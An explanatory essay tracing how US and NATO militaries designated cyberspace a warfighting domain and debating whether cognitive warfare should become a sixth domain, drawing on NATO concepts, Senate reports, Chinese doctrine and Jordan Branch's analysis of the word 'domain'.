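# What the militarization of cyberspace predicts for treating minds as a warfighting domain

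## What a warfighting domain is and how cyberspace became one

A warfighting domain is an area of activity for which a military organizes, trains and equips forces. The United States military recognizes five: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Cyberspace, the global domain of interdependent networks, computers and embedded processors, joined the list in 2004. Over the next fourteen years, the Pentagon built a command for it, and that command began continuous operations against adversaries in foreign networks. Armed forces in the United States, NATO and China are now writing doctrine for cognitive warfare, which targets how people perceive, judge and decide. Some militaries already treat the mind as a domain of its own. Cyberspace is the nearest precedent for what might follow, but using it requires knowing what the official decision to treat it as a domain consisted of and when each part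 happened.

### What a domain is for

The idea of a warfighting domain is older than the term. In the National Security Act of 1947, Congress provided for three military departments, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, on the premise that fighting on land, at sea and in the air takes different expertise. Each service recruits and equips people for its own environment and hands them to joint commanders, who run the operations. Kelley (2008), an Army colonel at the Army War College, observed in *Cyberspace Domain* that the services share every battlefield, yet each "jealously covets" the domain where it has primacy. Designating a domain therefore raises practical questions, such as who trains the specialists and who argues for their budget.

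For decades, officers spoke of land, sea and air as the three physical "dimensions", Heftye (2017) recalled in *The Strategy Bridge*. According to *What's in a Name?* (Branch, 2020), a study of the language of American cyber policy, the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms did not define "domains" until 1999. Heftye, a retired Air Force officer, traces the word to the confidence that followed the Cold War and the 1991 Gulf War, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, were writing about "full-spectrum dominance". "Domain" and "dominance" share a Latin root related to ownership. Planners probably also had little need for a general term until they wanted to add information, which, unlike land, sea and air, is not a physical place.

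Donnelly and Farley complained in *Defining the 'Domain' in Multi-Domain* that the main American manual on joint operations uses the word "domain" without defining it. British doctrine writers chose "environment" instead, because they thought "domain" implies a dominion that forces at sea or in the air hold only briefly. Heftye goes further, arguing that the effects of cyber operations are almost wholly virtual, so classing cyberspace with land and sea encourages officers to apply ideas from those domains that do not fit.

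*What is the Utility of the Fifth Domain?*, by the Royal Air Force squadron leader Withers, gives the best short defense of calling cyberspace a domain. Withers points out that a domain can also mean a sphere of activity or knowledge, and that working in networks takes people with unusual skills and a chain of command that understands them. The aeroplane posed the same problem a century ago, and militaries eventually solved it by creating separate air forces. Withers also reports the scholar Thomas Rid's charge that the "fifth domain" began as an Air Force lobbying gimmick, along with Rid's concession that this does not make the idea useless. Heftye may well be right about the physics and Withers about the personnel, but the personnel matter more for predicting what a designation leads to, because recruits and money go to organizations.

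### From information to cyberspace

In the 1990s the Pentagon used the term "information warfare". The department issued a classified directive under that title in 1992, and an influential Air Force document of 1995 broadened the concept to cover computer attacks, propaganda and the physical destruction of communications equipment. Officials were also learning how vulnerable their own networks were. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, programmers from the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, played the attackers against military defenders. In 1998, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History*, the department set up a joint task force for computer network defense. The Joint Chiefs named cyberspace as a domain six years later.

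The Joint Chiefs of Staff described information as a domain before cyberspace became one. *Joint Vision 2020* (2000), their blueprint for the next two decades, was released on May 30, 2000 (Garamone, 2000). It predicted that operations in the "information domain" would come to matter as much as those at sea, on land, in the air and in space, and that information operations might grow into a separate mission with its own organizations and trained specialists. Yet it also described information as a target, a weapon and a resource. Branch sees this ambiguity as a weakness. Commanders had always depended on information, so it was unclear which part of the domain was new.

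According to Kelley, the 2001 edition of the joint operations manual listed information as a fifth warfighting domain, which led to an intense argument among the services. They could not agree on what the domain covered or who should have it. By late 2006 the manual listed only four domains and called information an "environment" instead.

In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *National Military Strategy* (2004), a passage on securing the battlespace contains a single sentence requiring the armed forces to operate across "the air, land, sea, space and cyberspace domains". The passage does not explain the term, and elsewhere the strategy still refers to "physical and information domains". Cyber Command's official history treats the sentence listing cyberspace as the moment when the Joint Chiefs declared it a domain of conflict, but the sentence reads more like a change in wording than a formal declaration.

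In December 2005 the Air Force added cyberspace to its mission statement, alongside air and space. About a year later its civilian head, Michael Wynne, announced a unit for attack and defense in cyberspace. His address *Cyberspace as a Domain* provoked leaders of the other services, who did not want the Air Force to dominate the new field.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave their reasoning in *The National Military Strategy for Cyberspace Operations* (December 2006), a classified document that the government later released in part. They acknowledged that joint doctrine listed only four domains, but called cyberspace one anyway because doing so "establishes a foundation to understand and define its place in military operations". Their working definition was a domain in which people use electronics and the electromagnetic spectrum to store, modify and exchange data through networked systems. The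 Pentagon's dictionary still defined cyberspace as a "notional" environment at the time.

In May 2008 the Deputy Secretary of Defense officially defined cyberspace as a global domain within the information environment, consisting of interdependent networks of information technology and the data in them, including the internet, telecommunications networks, computer systems and embedded processors. Withers, who cites a count of at least twelve Pentagon definitions, points out that this one covers data as well as machines and extends beyond the internet, so a weapon's onboard computer with no outside connection can fall within the domain.

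The same year, someone inserted an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and code that a foreign intelligence agency had placed on the drive spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems. William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, described the incident in *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010), a *Foreign Affairs* article announcing that the Pentagon had "formally recognized cyberspace as a new domain of warfare". The military already treated cyberspace as a domain, but the announcement startled civilian agencies, and their quarrel with the Pentagon shows why the word had effects outside doctrine. Lynn's language had been softer in 2009, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates approved the creation of Cyber Command and Lynn insisted that the command was "not the militarization of cyberspace" (U.S. Air Force, *Deputy defense secretary outlines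 protections for information*).

Cyber Command had been running for more than a year when the Department of Defense (2011) published its *Strategy for Operating in Cyberspace*. The first of the strategy's five initiatives was to treat cyberspace as an operational domain, so that the department could "organize, train, and equip" there as it did elsewhere. Officials conceded that the networks were man-made, often privately owned and mostly put to civilian use, but they still called the domain idea a "critical organizing concept." In the 2015 and 2018 revisions, Branch notes, the Pentagon assumed that cyberspace was a domain and no longer argued for it. NATO governments recognized cyberspace as a domain of operations at their Warsaw summit in July 2016.

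### Psychological operations and the mind

The 2008 definition places cyberspace within the information environment, which consists of the people, organizations and systems that collect, process, spread or act on information. In their 2006 strategy, the Joint Chiefs divided this environment into physical, informational and cognitive dimensions. They placed cyberspace in the first two and wrote that it provided "a link into the cognitive dimension", through which operators could reach people's minds.

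Armies tried to influence people's minds long before they had computer networks. Psychological operations, or PSYOP, are planned military messages meant to change the attitudes or behavior of foreign audiences, classically through leaflets, loudspeakers and radio broadcasts. For years the US military officially called them military information support operations. The broader term "influence operation" covers any coordinated effort, open or hidden, by a state or its agents to change what an audience believes or does. For example, an intelligence service that runs a network of fake social media accounts is conducting an influence operation, even if no soldier is involved.

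Cognitive warfare is military and related action meant to change or degrade how people perceive, reason and decide, or to protect one's own side from such action. It goes beyond the particular messages of psychological operations to target the audience's ability to judge. Militaries still disagree on the definition.

American doctrine originally grouped PSYOP with computer network operations. Kelley lists both among the five core information operations of the time, along with military deception, operations security and electronic warfare. In principle, the human side was if anything more important. *Joint Vision 2020* called the human decision maker the "ultimate target" of information operations and named the opinion of an adversary population as a possible object of attack. It also acknowledged that commanders would struggle to measure what an information operation had done to somebody's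 thinking, which can't be photographed like a destroyed bridge. Information operations also seldom affect only the two opposing sides, according to a 2006 RAND report quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2007).

American planners also treated minds as a domain for a few years. Heftye found that in August 2005 the Joint Chiefs published a concept for future operations that named "human (cognitive, moral, and social) domains" beside the physical and virtual ones. The 2009 version dropped them and kept the five now-familiar domains. Within a decade, American planners had tried "information", "human" and "cyberspace" as domains and kept only cyberspace. Some European forces have since returned to the idea. *There Is No Need For A Cognitive Domain*, which opposes the step, lists the Spanish and Polish armed forces as having established a cognitive domain and describes a debate within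 NATO about whether to do the same.

### Reasoning from a single case

The designation of cyberspace as a warfighting domain was followed by a command, funding, legal authority and standing operations. To use this history to forecast what will happen with minds, one has to identify what caused each of these developments and ask whether the same cause is at work in the case of minds. Resemblance between the two cases is not enough, and neither is officials' use of the word "domain" for both.

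One explanation for the creation of Cyber Command is that the military had its own machines to defend. In 2011 the Department of Defense was running more than 15,000 networks and seven million computing devices, and the infected flash drive had shown how much harm a single lapse could do. If this need produced the command, the precedent applies poorly to minds, because an army has its own soldiers to protect from manipulation but does not administer a population's beliefs as it administers a network. Another explanation is that services and agencies were competing for a newly named field and the funding attached to it. Such rivalry would carry over very well to minds. The two explanations are compatible, and their relative weight has to be judged separately for each result of militarizing cyberspace.

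The 2004 designation cannot have caused the 1998 task force. It could have contributed to the command that Gates ordered in 2009, but so could the intrusions into government and corporate networks in the mid-2000s and the 2008 breach, and the dates alone cannot show how much each contributed. Branch, who makes the strongest claim for the label's power, says that it worked "probabilistically, not deterministically", and acknowledges other pressures, including the general turn toward military solutions after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and funding procedures that make it hard to add a new task across existing organizations.

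This is also one case in one country, and we can't compare it with a United States that suffered the same intrusions but never called cyberspace a domain. The nearest substitute is the information domain of 2000 and 2001, which the Joint Chiefs backed but which disappeared from joint doctrine within about five years. The comparison is rough, because "information" was a vaguer idea than "cyberspace" and much of its computer side moved under the new name. Still, it counts against any forecast that relies on the label alone.

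## How far cognitive warfare has been written into doctrine

Few armed forces have made cognition a warfighting domain, though Spain's and Poland's reportedly have. NATO has approved a concept for cognitive warfare but has not added cognition to its five domains, and the Pentagon has yet to publish a definition that a Senate committee asked for. Chinese military writers discuss "cognitive domain operations" openly, although most of China's operating regulations are secret.

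These texts differ in authority. Doctrine sets out how existing forces operate, and commanders train their people to follow it. A concept comes earlier. In it, a headquarters describes how forces should fight in the future, so that exercises can test the idea before anyone rewrites a manual. Research studies are not binding on anyone, and much of the writing on cognitive warfare is advocacy by serving or retired officers who want their governments to do more.

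### NATO has a concept but little doctrine

In 2020 the Innovation Hub of Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that plans NATO's future forces, began studying cognitive warfare and suggested that NATO consider a sixth domain, the "Human Domain". The alliance did not adopt it. Its 2021 long-range military plan instead made "cognitive superiority", roughly a better understanding of the situation and the adversary, one of five goals for developing its forces. The Military Committee, NATO's senior military body, then ordered a concept on cognitive warfare.

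NATO Allied Command Transformation was still drafting its Cognitive Warfare Concept when it published *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (2024), which gave the Concept two purposes. It would explain how adversaries manipulate public opinion and disrupt decisions, and set out how NATO could become harder to manipulate and better able to compete "in the cognitive dimension". More than 20 member countries contributed.

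NATO approved the Concept in 2025. It defines cognitive warfare as "the fight for cognitive superiority", a contest throughout peace, crisis and war in which each side coordinates military and non-military activities to gain and protect an advantage. The definition does not contain the word "domain".

The Concept has an offensive side. In *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept*, a personal article by the Concept's architect, Krewson (2025) lists psychological operations, deception and offensive cyber operations among the tools that militaries use against adversaries, with operational security and defensive cyber work as protection. Krewson wants NATO to be able "not just to defend but to contest", and reports that speakers at a NATO communicators' conference in September 2025 urged the alliance to treat the cognitive threat as "a contested domain in its own right". NATO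 has not adopted that position as policy.

NATO's Chief Scientist, Steen Søndergaard, also published a research report in 2025, *Cognitive Warfare*, with a disclaimer that it does not represent the official position of NATO or its governments. It repeats the Concept's definition and names three functions for research to support: degrading adversaries' ability to influence allied behavior, improving human and technological cognition above its present level, and helping people withstand and recover from attacks on their thinking. *Cognitive Warfare* states that cognition is "not recognized as a separate domain" and calls cognitive warfare a "cross-cutting effect dimension" instead.

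The scientists describe their studies as purely defensive, yet Søndergaard's foreword calls for investment in the ability to "defend against and conduct" cognitive warfare. The two are compatible, since defensive research can inform a military that also plans attacks. Outsiders can check only part of the work because NATO has cleared just six of the 20 research activities it has started since 2019, which involve 26 allied and partner nations, for public release.

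Much of the research starts from a model that a NATO specialist team built to connect the relevant sciences. Its three pillars are neuroscience, behavioral science, and social and cultural science. Four other fields cut across them: how people make sense of events, the effects an attacker seeks, the methods the attacker uses, and the technologies that help. The team tied the model to the OODA loop, the American officer John Boyd's description of a decision as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. An attacker can interfere at any point in the cycle, for example by feeding a commander false reports or making true ones hard to interpret.

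NATO's manuals are less ambitious than the Concept. *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword*, a September 2026 essay in the online Small Wars Journal, argued that officers read the Allied Joint Publications on strategic communications as instructions to rebut other people's stories. Member countries have also left most of the agreed capability targets for strategic communications unmet.

The essay takes its remedy from cyberspace. It invokes the theory behind persistent engagement, US Cyber Command's approach of operating continuously against adversaries in foreign networks, and argues that a side which only responds permanently gives up the initiative. The essay adopts "the logic rather than the method" of that approach. NATO would send truthful, openly attributed messages into adversaries' information space under standing peacetime authority, much as it polices Baltic airspace without convening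 its council for every interception. Civilian institutions in each country would protect the public at home.

The authors admit that evidence for the effectiveness of influence operations "of every flavor is thin". Their best example is the British response to the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury. Britain quickly released intelligence blaming Russian military intelligence, and almost 30 countries expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats and intelligence officers. After the 2006 murder of Alexander Litvinenko, Britain took nearly a decade to release its intelligence, and no coalition formed. The contrast suggests that speed helped, but relations with Russia had deteriorated badly between the two cases, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of speed.

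### The missing American definition

The American effort started with a July 2025 report on the fiscal 2026 defense bill, in which the Senate Armed Services Committee found that officials often conflated information warfare, information operations, cyberwarfare, cognitive warfare and influence operations, and that this contributed to "a lack of strategic clarity". According to a Washington Times article reposted on the website Station HYPO, the committee gave the Pentagon until March 31, 2026, to define cognitive warfare, relate it to existing doctrine such as psychological operations, and identify the organizations responsible for it. The committee also wanted an assessment of "narrative intelligence", meaning intelligence about the story an adversary is trying to build.

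Commentators usually attribute this order to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law. But *Defining Cognitive Warfare* (2026), a response to the order that Bonnie Rushing, an Air Force senior master sergeant, and colleagues published in Small Wars Journal, cites the committee's report. The two are easy to confuse because Congress's official record lists the report under the title of the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Departments generally follow instructions in committee reports, but those instructions do not have the force of a statute, so the mandate is probably weaker than its advocates suggest.

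The deadline passed without a public definition. In *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (Small Wars Journal, September 2026), the researcher Robert Green wrote that the new National Defense Strategy did not provide one either, and that some people considered the concept "dead on arrival" inside the Pentagon. Green does not name them, so it is hard to know how widespread the view is. The department does not appear to have published a definition since, though it may have sent Congress an unpublished report.

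Meanwhile the Strategic Capabilities Office, a part of the Pentagon that adapts existing technology to new military uses, has started a cognitive warfare initiative. According to The Washington Times (2026), Sam Gray, the office's chief technology officer for autonomy and AI, told an industry conference in Honolulu that the aim was to "disrupt the cognition and the thinking ability of an adversary" and that the office would produce new capabilities within three to five years. One project, Basic Information Awareness Operations, will use commercial technology to detect enemy material and to produce text, video and audio in response. Gray also wants to measure whether a narrative "resonated" and to retrain the models if it did not.

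Section 233 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the defense bill that the committee sent to the full U.S. Senate in June 2026, would require a report on emerging technologies "to support Department of Defense cognitive warfare", including AI, synthetic media and "neuroscience-based influence technologies". The wording implies that the department already had a cognitive warfare mission, although it had not yet told the senators publicly what the term meant.

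A military can evidently start using a label, and spending money under it, while officials are still arguing about what it covers. After the Joint Chiefs listed cyberspace as a domain, the Pentagon took four years to settle on an official definition. The missing definition is therefore less reassuring for opponents of a new domain than it may seem.

The order to identify responsible organizations may be harder to carry out than the order to write a definition. In *Cognitive Warfare* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), retired officers Charles Cleveland, Daniel Brookes and David Maxwell list the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the intelligence agencies and the individual services among those with relevant skills, and they want a lead office. Disagreement over who would control "information" helped remove it from the list of domains after 2001, and at least as many organizations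 could claim responsibility for cognition.

Cleveland and colleagues also want the Pentagon to build on the Chief Scientist's work. They argue that NATO's framing supports placing the cognitive domain alongside land, sea, air, space and cyber, because adversaries already treat it that way. Green likewise credits NATO's scientists with describing cognition as a proposed sixth domain. Such a proposal circulated in NATO research circles, but the Chief Scientist's report states that the alliance does not recognize a sixth domain. American readers could easily conclude that NATO has already recognized one.

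### China's cognitive domain operations

China's military, the People's Liberation Army, has an older framework called the "three warfares". Public opinion warfare uses media to build support at home and abroad, psychological warfare targets an opponent's will to fight, and legal warfare uses legal arguments to justify China's conduct and constrain the opponent's.

Chinese military writings quoted by The Washington Times describe "cognitive domain operations" that "directly target human will, beliefs, thoughts and psychology" to change an opponent's decisions. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, describes effects that combine "the physical, informational, and cognitive dimensions", the same three dimensions the American Joint Chiefs used to divide the information environment in 2006. The stated goal is "subduing the enemy without fighting", a phrase from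 Sun Tzu's *The Art of War*.

Cognitive warfare includes physical action, so a military exercise can be part of a cognitive operation. Rushing and colleagues, in Small Wars Journal, cite the Pentagon's 2025 report to Congress, which describes how Beijing puts pressure on Taiwan by combining exercises with proxy accounts that exaggerate Chinese military strength and spread disinformation about whether allies would intervene. None of the three warfares alone covers that combination.

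Chinese writers also describe "mind superiority" (*zhinaoquan*) as an objective. According to *Cognitive Warfare Is Something You Do*, from the commentator's newsletter 360isr, they treat cognitive warfare as a set of operations, from deterrence to deception, that staffs plan, fund, carry out and assess. NATO's Concept instead describes a contest that is always under way, whatever any one military does. The Chinese version is easier to turn into orders because a commander can assign specific operations to units.

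Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this is binding doctrine. An article in the official military press shows what officers are allowed to discuss and probably what their superiors favor, but not what a unit must do. American analysts also tend to select the most alarming passages. An earlier Pentagon report describes China as "exploring" ways to exploit neuroscience and psychology, which falls short of having such weapons in service. Even so, Chinese writers used "cognitive domain" as an ordinary operational term while the Americans were still debating it.

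Russia's closest equivalent is reflexive control, feeding an opponent information that leads it to choose, by its own reasoning, what Moscow wants. Russian practice also includes sabotage and military exercises, according to 360isr. France hosted the first NATO scientific meeting on cognitive warfare in June 2021, where one contribution proposed the "cognitive domain" as a sixth domain of operations. Japan's 2022 National Defense Strategy treats the cognitive dimension as part of information warfare. Taiwan's National Security Bureau, an intelligence agency, tracks Chinese activity and counted more than 45,000 fake online accounts in 2025, up from 28,216 the year before.

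### Three definitions applied to one operation

The definition of cognitive warfare determines which operations, and eventually which units, fall under it. NATO's definition covers any coordinated activity aimed at a cognitive advantage. Rushing and colleagues propose that the United States instead define cognitive warfare as a "sustained and adaptive contest over human decision-making" in which each side tries to shape or disrupt how the other perceives, interprets, judges and acts. They would assess success by measures such as how long an opponent takes to decide, how often it reverses its decisions and how quickly it recovers.

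A much narrower definition would cover only the protection of friendly forces and leave out attack. It could borrow wording from Rushing and colleagues, who define "cognitive defenses" as operations and capacities that protect minds from manipulation and preserve sound decisions. They apply the term to civilians as well as soldiers, however, and treat defense as half of the contest.

An invented operation, adapted from an example in Small Wars Journal's essay on NATO doctrine, illustrates the difference. An army destroys a bridge in an enemy city because its planners expect residents to conclude that their government cannot protect them. It then floods the enemy's headquarters with contradictory damage reports and drops leaflets telling nearby soldiers that their commanders have abandoned them. Before the strike, it trained its own staff to spot forged orders the enemy was likely to send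 in reply.

| | NATO's definition | Decision-centered proposal | Protection of friendly forces only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test for inclusion** | Is the purpose a cognitive advantage? | Does it shape, disrupt or protect human decisions? | Does it protect the judgment of the military's own people? |
| **Bridge strike** | Included, because of why planners chose the target | Included if it disrupts enemy decisions | Excluded |
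| **Contradictory reports** | Included | Included, as the clearest case | Excluded |
| **Leaflets** | Included | Included if they disrupt decisions; otherwise PSYOP | Excluded |
| **Staff training** | Included | Included, as defense | Included |

Under NATO's definition, the bridge strike counts as cognitive warfare only because of the planners' motive. If they had chosen the same bridge to stop supplies, the strike's effect on residents would be a byproduct. The rule is workable inside a headquarters, where planners record their reasons, but outsiders would struggle to apply it. Commanders also often choose a target for several reasons at once.

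The decision-centered proposal has a different difficulty. It replaces the planner's intention with an effect on decisions, which is hard to observe in wartime. An enemy staff that takes six hours to respond may have believed the contradictory reports, or it may have been short of fuel. Gray wants to measure whether a narrative worked, which is hard for the same reason. Counting views and shares is easier, which probably explains why practitioners do it even though Rushing and colleagues consider it the wrong measure.

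The two definitions also differ on machines, since Krewson includes attacks on "human and machine cognition" while Rushing and colleagues limit the target to human minds. Suppose the army in the example aimed its contradictory reports at software that sorts intelligence for the enemy's headquarters. Krewson would count this as cognitive warfare even if it affected only the software, but Rushing and colleagues would count it only if it affected the officers who relied on the software. Cyber Command could reasonably claim the job in either case, so even the boundary between cyberspace and cognition is unsettled.

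Under the narrow definition, the army would be left with training, security checks and procedures for verifying orders. That work resembles defending the military's own networks, which was one plausible reason for creating Cyber Command, but it includes no offensive mission for a new organization to seek. Green writes in Small Wars Journal that "the definition assigns the mission". Green's own definition centers on the personal data that lets an adversary tailor messages to individuals, so the mission would include data protection, foreign investment reviews and even the enforcement of children's privacy rules.

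### Should cognition be a sixth domain?

Advocates of a cognitive domain make a better argument when they point to military staffing than when they point to what adversaries are doing, as they often do. According to the essay on NATO doctrine, allies put officers with no background in psychology in charge of information capabilities because they are "good communicators", though no navy would let someone who had never served in submarines command one. Specialists then can't advance because people from outside their field fill the senior posts. Withers made much the same case for cyberspace.

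*Cognitive Warfare at the Crossroads* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) argues that an effective campaign would use both violent and non-violent means, but that in the United States intelligence agencies handle most of the non-violent work and conventional forces handle the violent kind. It also argues that cognitive warfare deserves its own resources because it operates on the biological, psychological and social levels at once. For example, a drug that dulls a commander's judgment can lead to bad orders, which can undermine a unit's trust in its leaders.

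The article's version of cognitive warfare is hard to assign to a single force because it includes drugs, directed energy and gene editing as well as memes and disinformation. Such a force would need pharmacologists, physicists and speechwriters, who probably lack the kind of shared expertise that unites a navy.

The political scientists Christoph Deppe and Gary Schaal made a related charge against NATO in 2024. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary of their article, Allied Command Transformation's concept suffers from "conceptual stretching", meaning it has been extended to so many cases that it no longer distinguishes one thing from another. They were criticizing a version that predates the Concept's approval, but the approved definition still seems open to the objection because it covers military and non-military activities from peacetime to war.

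Other skeptics think cognitive warfare is simply PSYOP with better tools. Rushing and colleagues reply that PSYOP usually involves one side sending messages to an audience, whereas in cognitive warfare both sides keep adapting. They add that an attacker can ruin a decision without changing anyone's attitude, by causing hesitation or flooding a staff with information.

Their reply works against the narrow claim about PSYOP but is weaker against a broader one. American doctrine in the 2000s already grouped PSYOP with military deception, and paralyzing an enemy staff with false reports is a familiar kind of deception. A PSYOP unit's opponent also adapts, whether or not the manual accounts for it. The main change is in the cost and precision of reaching individuals, both of which AI continues to improve. New tools can justify creating new units even if the activity is not a new kind of war.

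According to NATO's Chief Scientist, cognitive warfare differs from PSYOP partly because it need not target specific audiences and may proceed without the attacker knowing how it will change behavior. PSYOP requires planned activities and approved audiences. This distinction may describe Russian practice accurately, but it would be poor guidance for an allied commander, who has to tell lawyers and political leaders whom an operation will affect and how.

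The structural argument against making cognition a domain is that it is present in every domain. A pilot, a ship's captain and a network defender all make decisions that an enemy can try to corrupt, and NATO's approach to operating across domains already covers the cognitive dimension through the information environment. Supporters could answer that cyberspace also runs through every ship and aircraft and was still designated a domain. That answer has some force, but a military can list the equipment that makes up cyberspace and assign it to someone, whereas everyone who trains and commands officers is already responsible for their thinking.

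The personnel complaint can also be met without a new domain. US Special Operations Command has had its own budget and a role in training its people and following their careers since the late 1980s, although special operations have never been on the Pentagon's list of domains.

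## What the word "domain" did in the argument over cybersecurity

The political scientist Jordan Branch argues in *What's in a Name?* that calling cyberspace a domain mattered because it helped military officials win arguments with people who wanted someone else in charge of cybersecurity. A military activity can get a command and a budget without the label, as special operations forces did.

### From a label to a place

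When an official warns of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", listeners can recognize the comparison and dispute it. Branch uses the term "foundational metaphor" for a comparison that is harder to notice, which people make simply by using a particular word as a label. Someone who says that an attack happened "in cyberspace" is describing the internet as a location, even without meaning to claim that it is one.

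The phrase "cyberspace domain" suggests a fifth area like land, sea, air and outer space, and officers accordingly wrote about its "terrain", "high ground" and "ungoverned frontier". Calling it terrain implies that somebody should hold it, and most people accept that holding terrain is a job for soldiers. Neither word had to suggest territory. The internet activist John Perry Barlow's "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" (1996) used images that had nothing to do with territory, and to a mathematician a domain is a set of numbers.

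In 2019, General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, defended operations inside foreign networks by comparing them to naval operations. The Navy does not defend the country by staying in port, he wrote, and "the same logic applies in cyberspace." Branch points out that this comparison works only if cyberspace resembles a global commons such as the high seas. A foreign server is a poor match because it is in another country's territory and usually has an owner.

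Branch claims only that the word "domain" gave one side in a dispute reasons that audiences found obvious and left the other side short of replies. The theory does not require that the word changed anyone's beliefs, though it may have changed how some officers thought. Michael Hayden, a retired Air Force general who had run both the NSA and the CIA, wrote in Strategic Studies Quarterly (2011) that the domain concept "trips off the tongue" and was "liberating" when thinking about operations.

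Branch traced the change in dominant vocabulary through public and declassified military documents, preferring papers written at the time to later interviews because people tend to project current terms backwards. Officials wrote about "telecommunications" and "information systems" in the 1980s and "information warfare" in the 1990s. By the late 2000s they were writing almost entirely about "cyberspace", even in secret instructions on counterintelligence, which suggests the language was more than public relations. The Pentagon's own definition of cyberspace lists hardware, but the officers using the word pictured a space between the machines. The documents are good evidence of when the wording spread, but they can't show directly that anyone made a different decision because of it.

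### The agencies that objected

Hayden later recalled that Lynn's 2010 announcement of a new domain surprised officials at other American agencies as much as it did foreign readers, and the agencies protested at once. Part of the quarrel was about jurisdiction. Technology Liberation Front's *Military Cybersecurity* (2010) quotes Lynn asking policymakers to consider extending the NSA's defenses beyond government networks, for example to those of the commercial defense industry. The Department of Homeland Security was responsible for protecting civilian agencies and led protection of critical infrastructure.

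Branch notes that "information warfare" had never provoked such a reaction, and takes this as a sign that the new wording amounted to a larger claim. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the department with the most to lose did not exist until 2002.

The department replied in February 2011 with *A Civil Perspective on Cybersecurity*, written by its deputy secretary and one of its senior counselors (Lute and McConnell, 2011). "Cyberspace is not a war zone," they wrote, calling it "fundamentally a civilian space", comparable to a library, a marketplace or a school yard. They wanted users, companies and government to share responsibility for security. Manufacturers would ship products with strong security already switched on, and individuals would look after their computers as conscientious drivers look after their tires. They called the whole arrangement a "cyber-ecosystem",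 which included law and policy as well as technology.

Branch thinks this reply conceded too much. Armed forces operate on land, at sea and in the air, which are civilian spaces too, so calling cyberspace a civilian space doesn't keep the military out. Lute and McConnell described cyberspace as "a new domain of human activity", keeping the Pentagon's word while trying to give it a peaceful meaning.

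The Department of Homeland Security's usual vocabulary might have worked better in this argument. Since a presidential commission reported in 1997 on threats to civilian systems, officials outside the military had spoken of "critical infrastructure", which suggests something owners maintain, harden and repair. According to Branch, Homeland Security and the Defense Department defined cyberspace almost identically, except that Homeland Security did not call it a domain.

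The White House was also uneasy. KUNC's *Divisions Seen in Administration over Cyberthreats* (2011) reported that its cybersecurity adviser, Howard Schmidt, refused to use the term "cyberwar". A month later, WYSO's *Pentagon Strategy Prepares for War in Cyberspace* (2011) described the designation as one of the more controversial parts of the Pentagon's new strategy and said that some agencies feared a "militarization" of cyberspace. The Pentagon softened its wording slightly, perhaps because of the criticism, but still called cyberspace a domain. In Foreign Affairs' *The Pentagon's Cyberstrategy, One Year Later*, Lynn claimed to have announced an "operational domain", although his original article had said "domain of warfare".

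The Pentagon's language did not take civilian cyber defense away from Homeland Security, which later reorganized its cyber offices into a new Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The military gained most in operations abroad, which Homeland Security had never claimed.

Branch uses the 2016 election to illustrate the two vocabularies. After Russia interfered, Homeland Security focused on monitoring and protecting election systems. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2018 that cyberspace "needs to be looked at as a warfighting domain" and asked for authority to respond. On the day of that year's midterm elections, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at a Russian organization that officials suspected of spreading disinformation. Branch then imagines the Pentagon thinking in terms of infrastructure. The Pentagon's glossary describes infrastructure protection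 as measures such as adding redundancy, hardening and guarding, none of which involves entering an adversary's systems.

The two departments in the thought experiment also differed in their missions, their staff and the laws governing them. Even if Homeland Security had routinely talked about domains, it would not have had the authority or the staff to disable a network in Russia.

### The founding of Cyber Command

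Inside the Pentagon, the Air Force was the early favorite to take over cyberspace. By 1995 its writers were arguing that the information realm most resembled the air, and in November 2006 it set up a provisional Air Force Cyber Command (Butler, 2013, *Refocusing Cyber Warfare Thought*). In an interview with GCN (2007), an Air Force general named Elder defined the domain by its use of electronics and the electromagnetic spectrum. By that definition, the military had been operating there since the Second World War, with radar, telephone networks and the metal strips that aircraft drop to confuse radar. The definition suited the Air Force, which already had most of those skills.

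Officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted a joint organization instead, and Branch argues that the word "domain" helped them. If the debate had been only about "cyberspace", the Air Force could have said that operating there was more like flying than like fighting on land or at sea. Once officials described cyberspace as one of five domains, it seemed to deserve an organization parallel to those for the other four, and the Air Force already had a domain.

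The Pentagon declined in 2008 to make the Air Force command permanent. In 2009 Gates signed the memo establishing US Cyber Command, which combined defensive and offensive tasks and was meant to secure "freedom of action in cyberspace". The command began operating in 2010 at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA is based, and one officer led both organizations. It could therefore draw on the NSA's experts, but it was a separate body with authority to fight. Branch thinks the separation mattered because spies prefer to keep their access to a network secret and an attack usually reveals it.

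This account has two problems. First, the Air Force had itself promoted the label, in Rid's view as a lobbying device. If Branch is right, the label worked against the interests of its most energetic sponsor, which is possible but odd. Second, the Joint Chiefs were already listing space as a domain in 2000, yet an Air Force command ran military space operations until the Space Force became a separate service in 2019. Calling space a domain did not produce a separate organization for almost two decades.

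A simpler explanation is that the other services did not want the Air Force to control cyberspace and could accept a joint command as a compromise. According to Hayden, whom Branch quotes, planners could also present the link with the NSA to the Joint Chiefs as a way to add combat power at little cost to the services.

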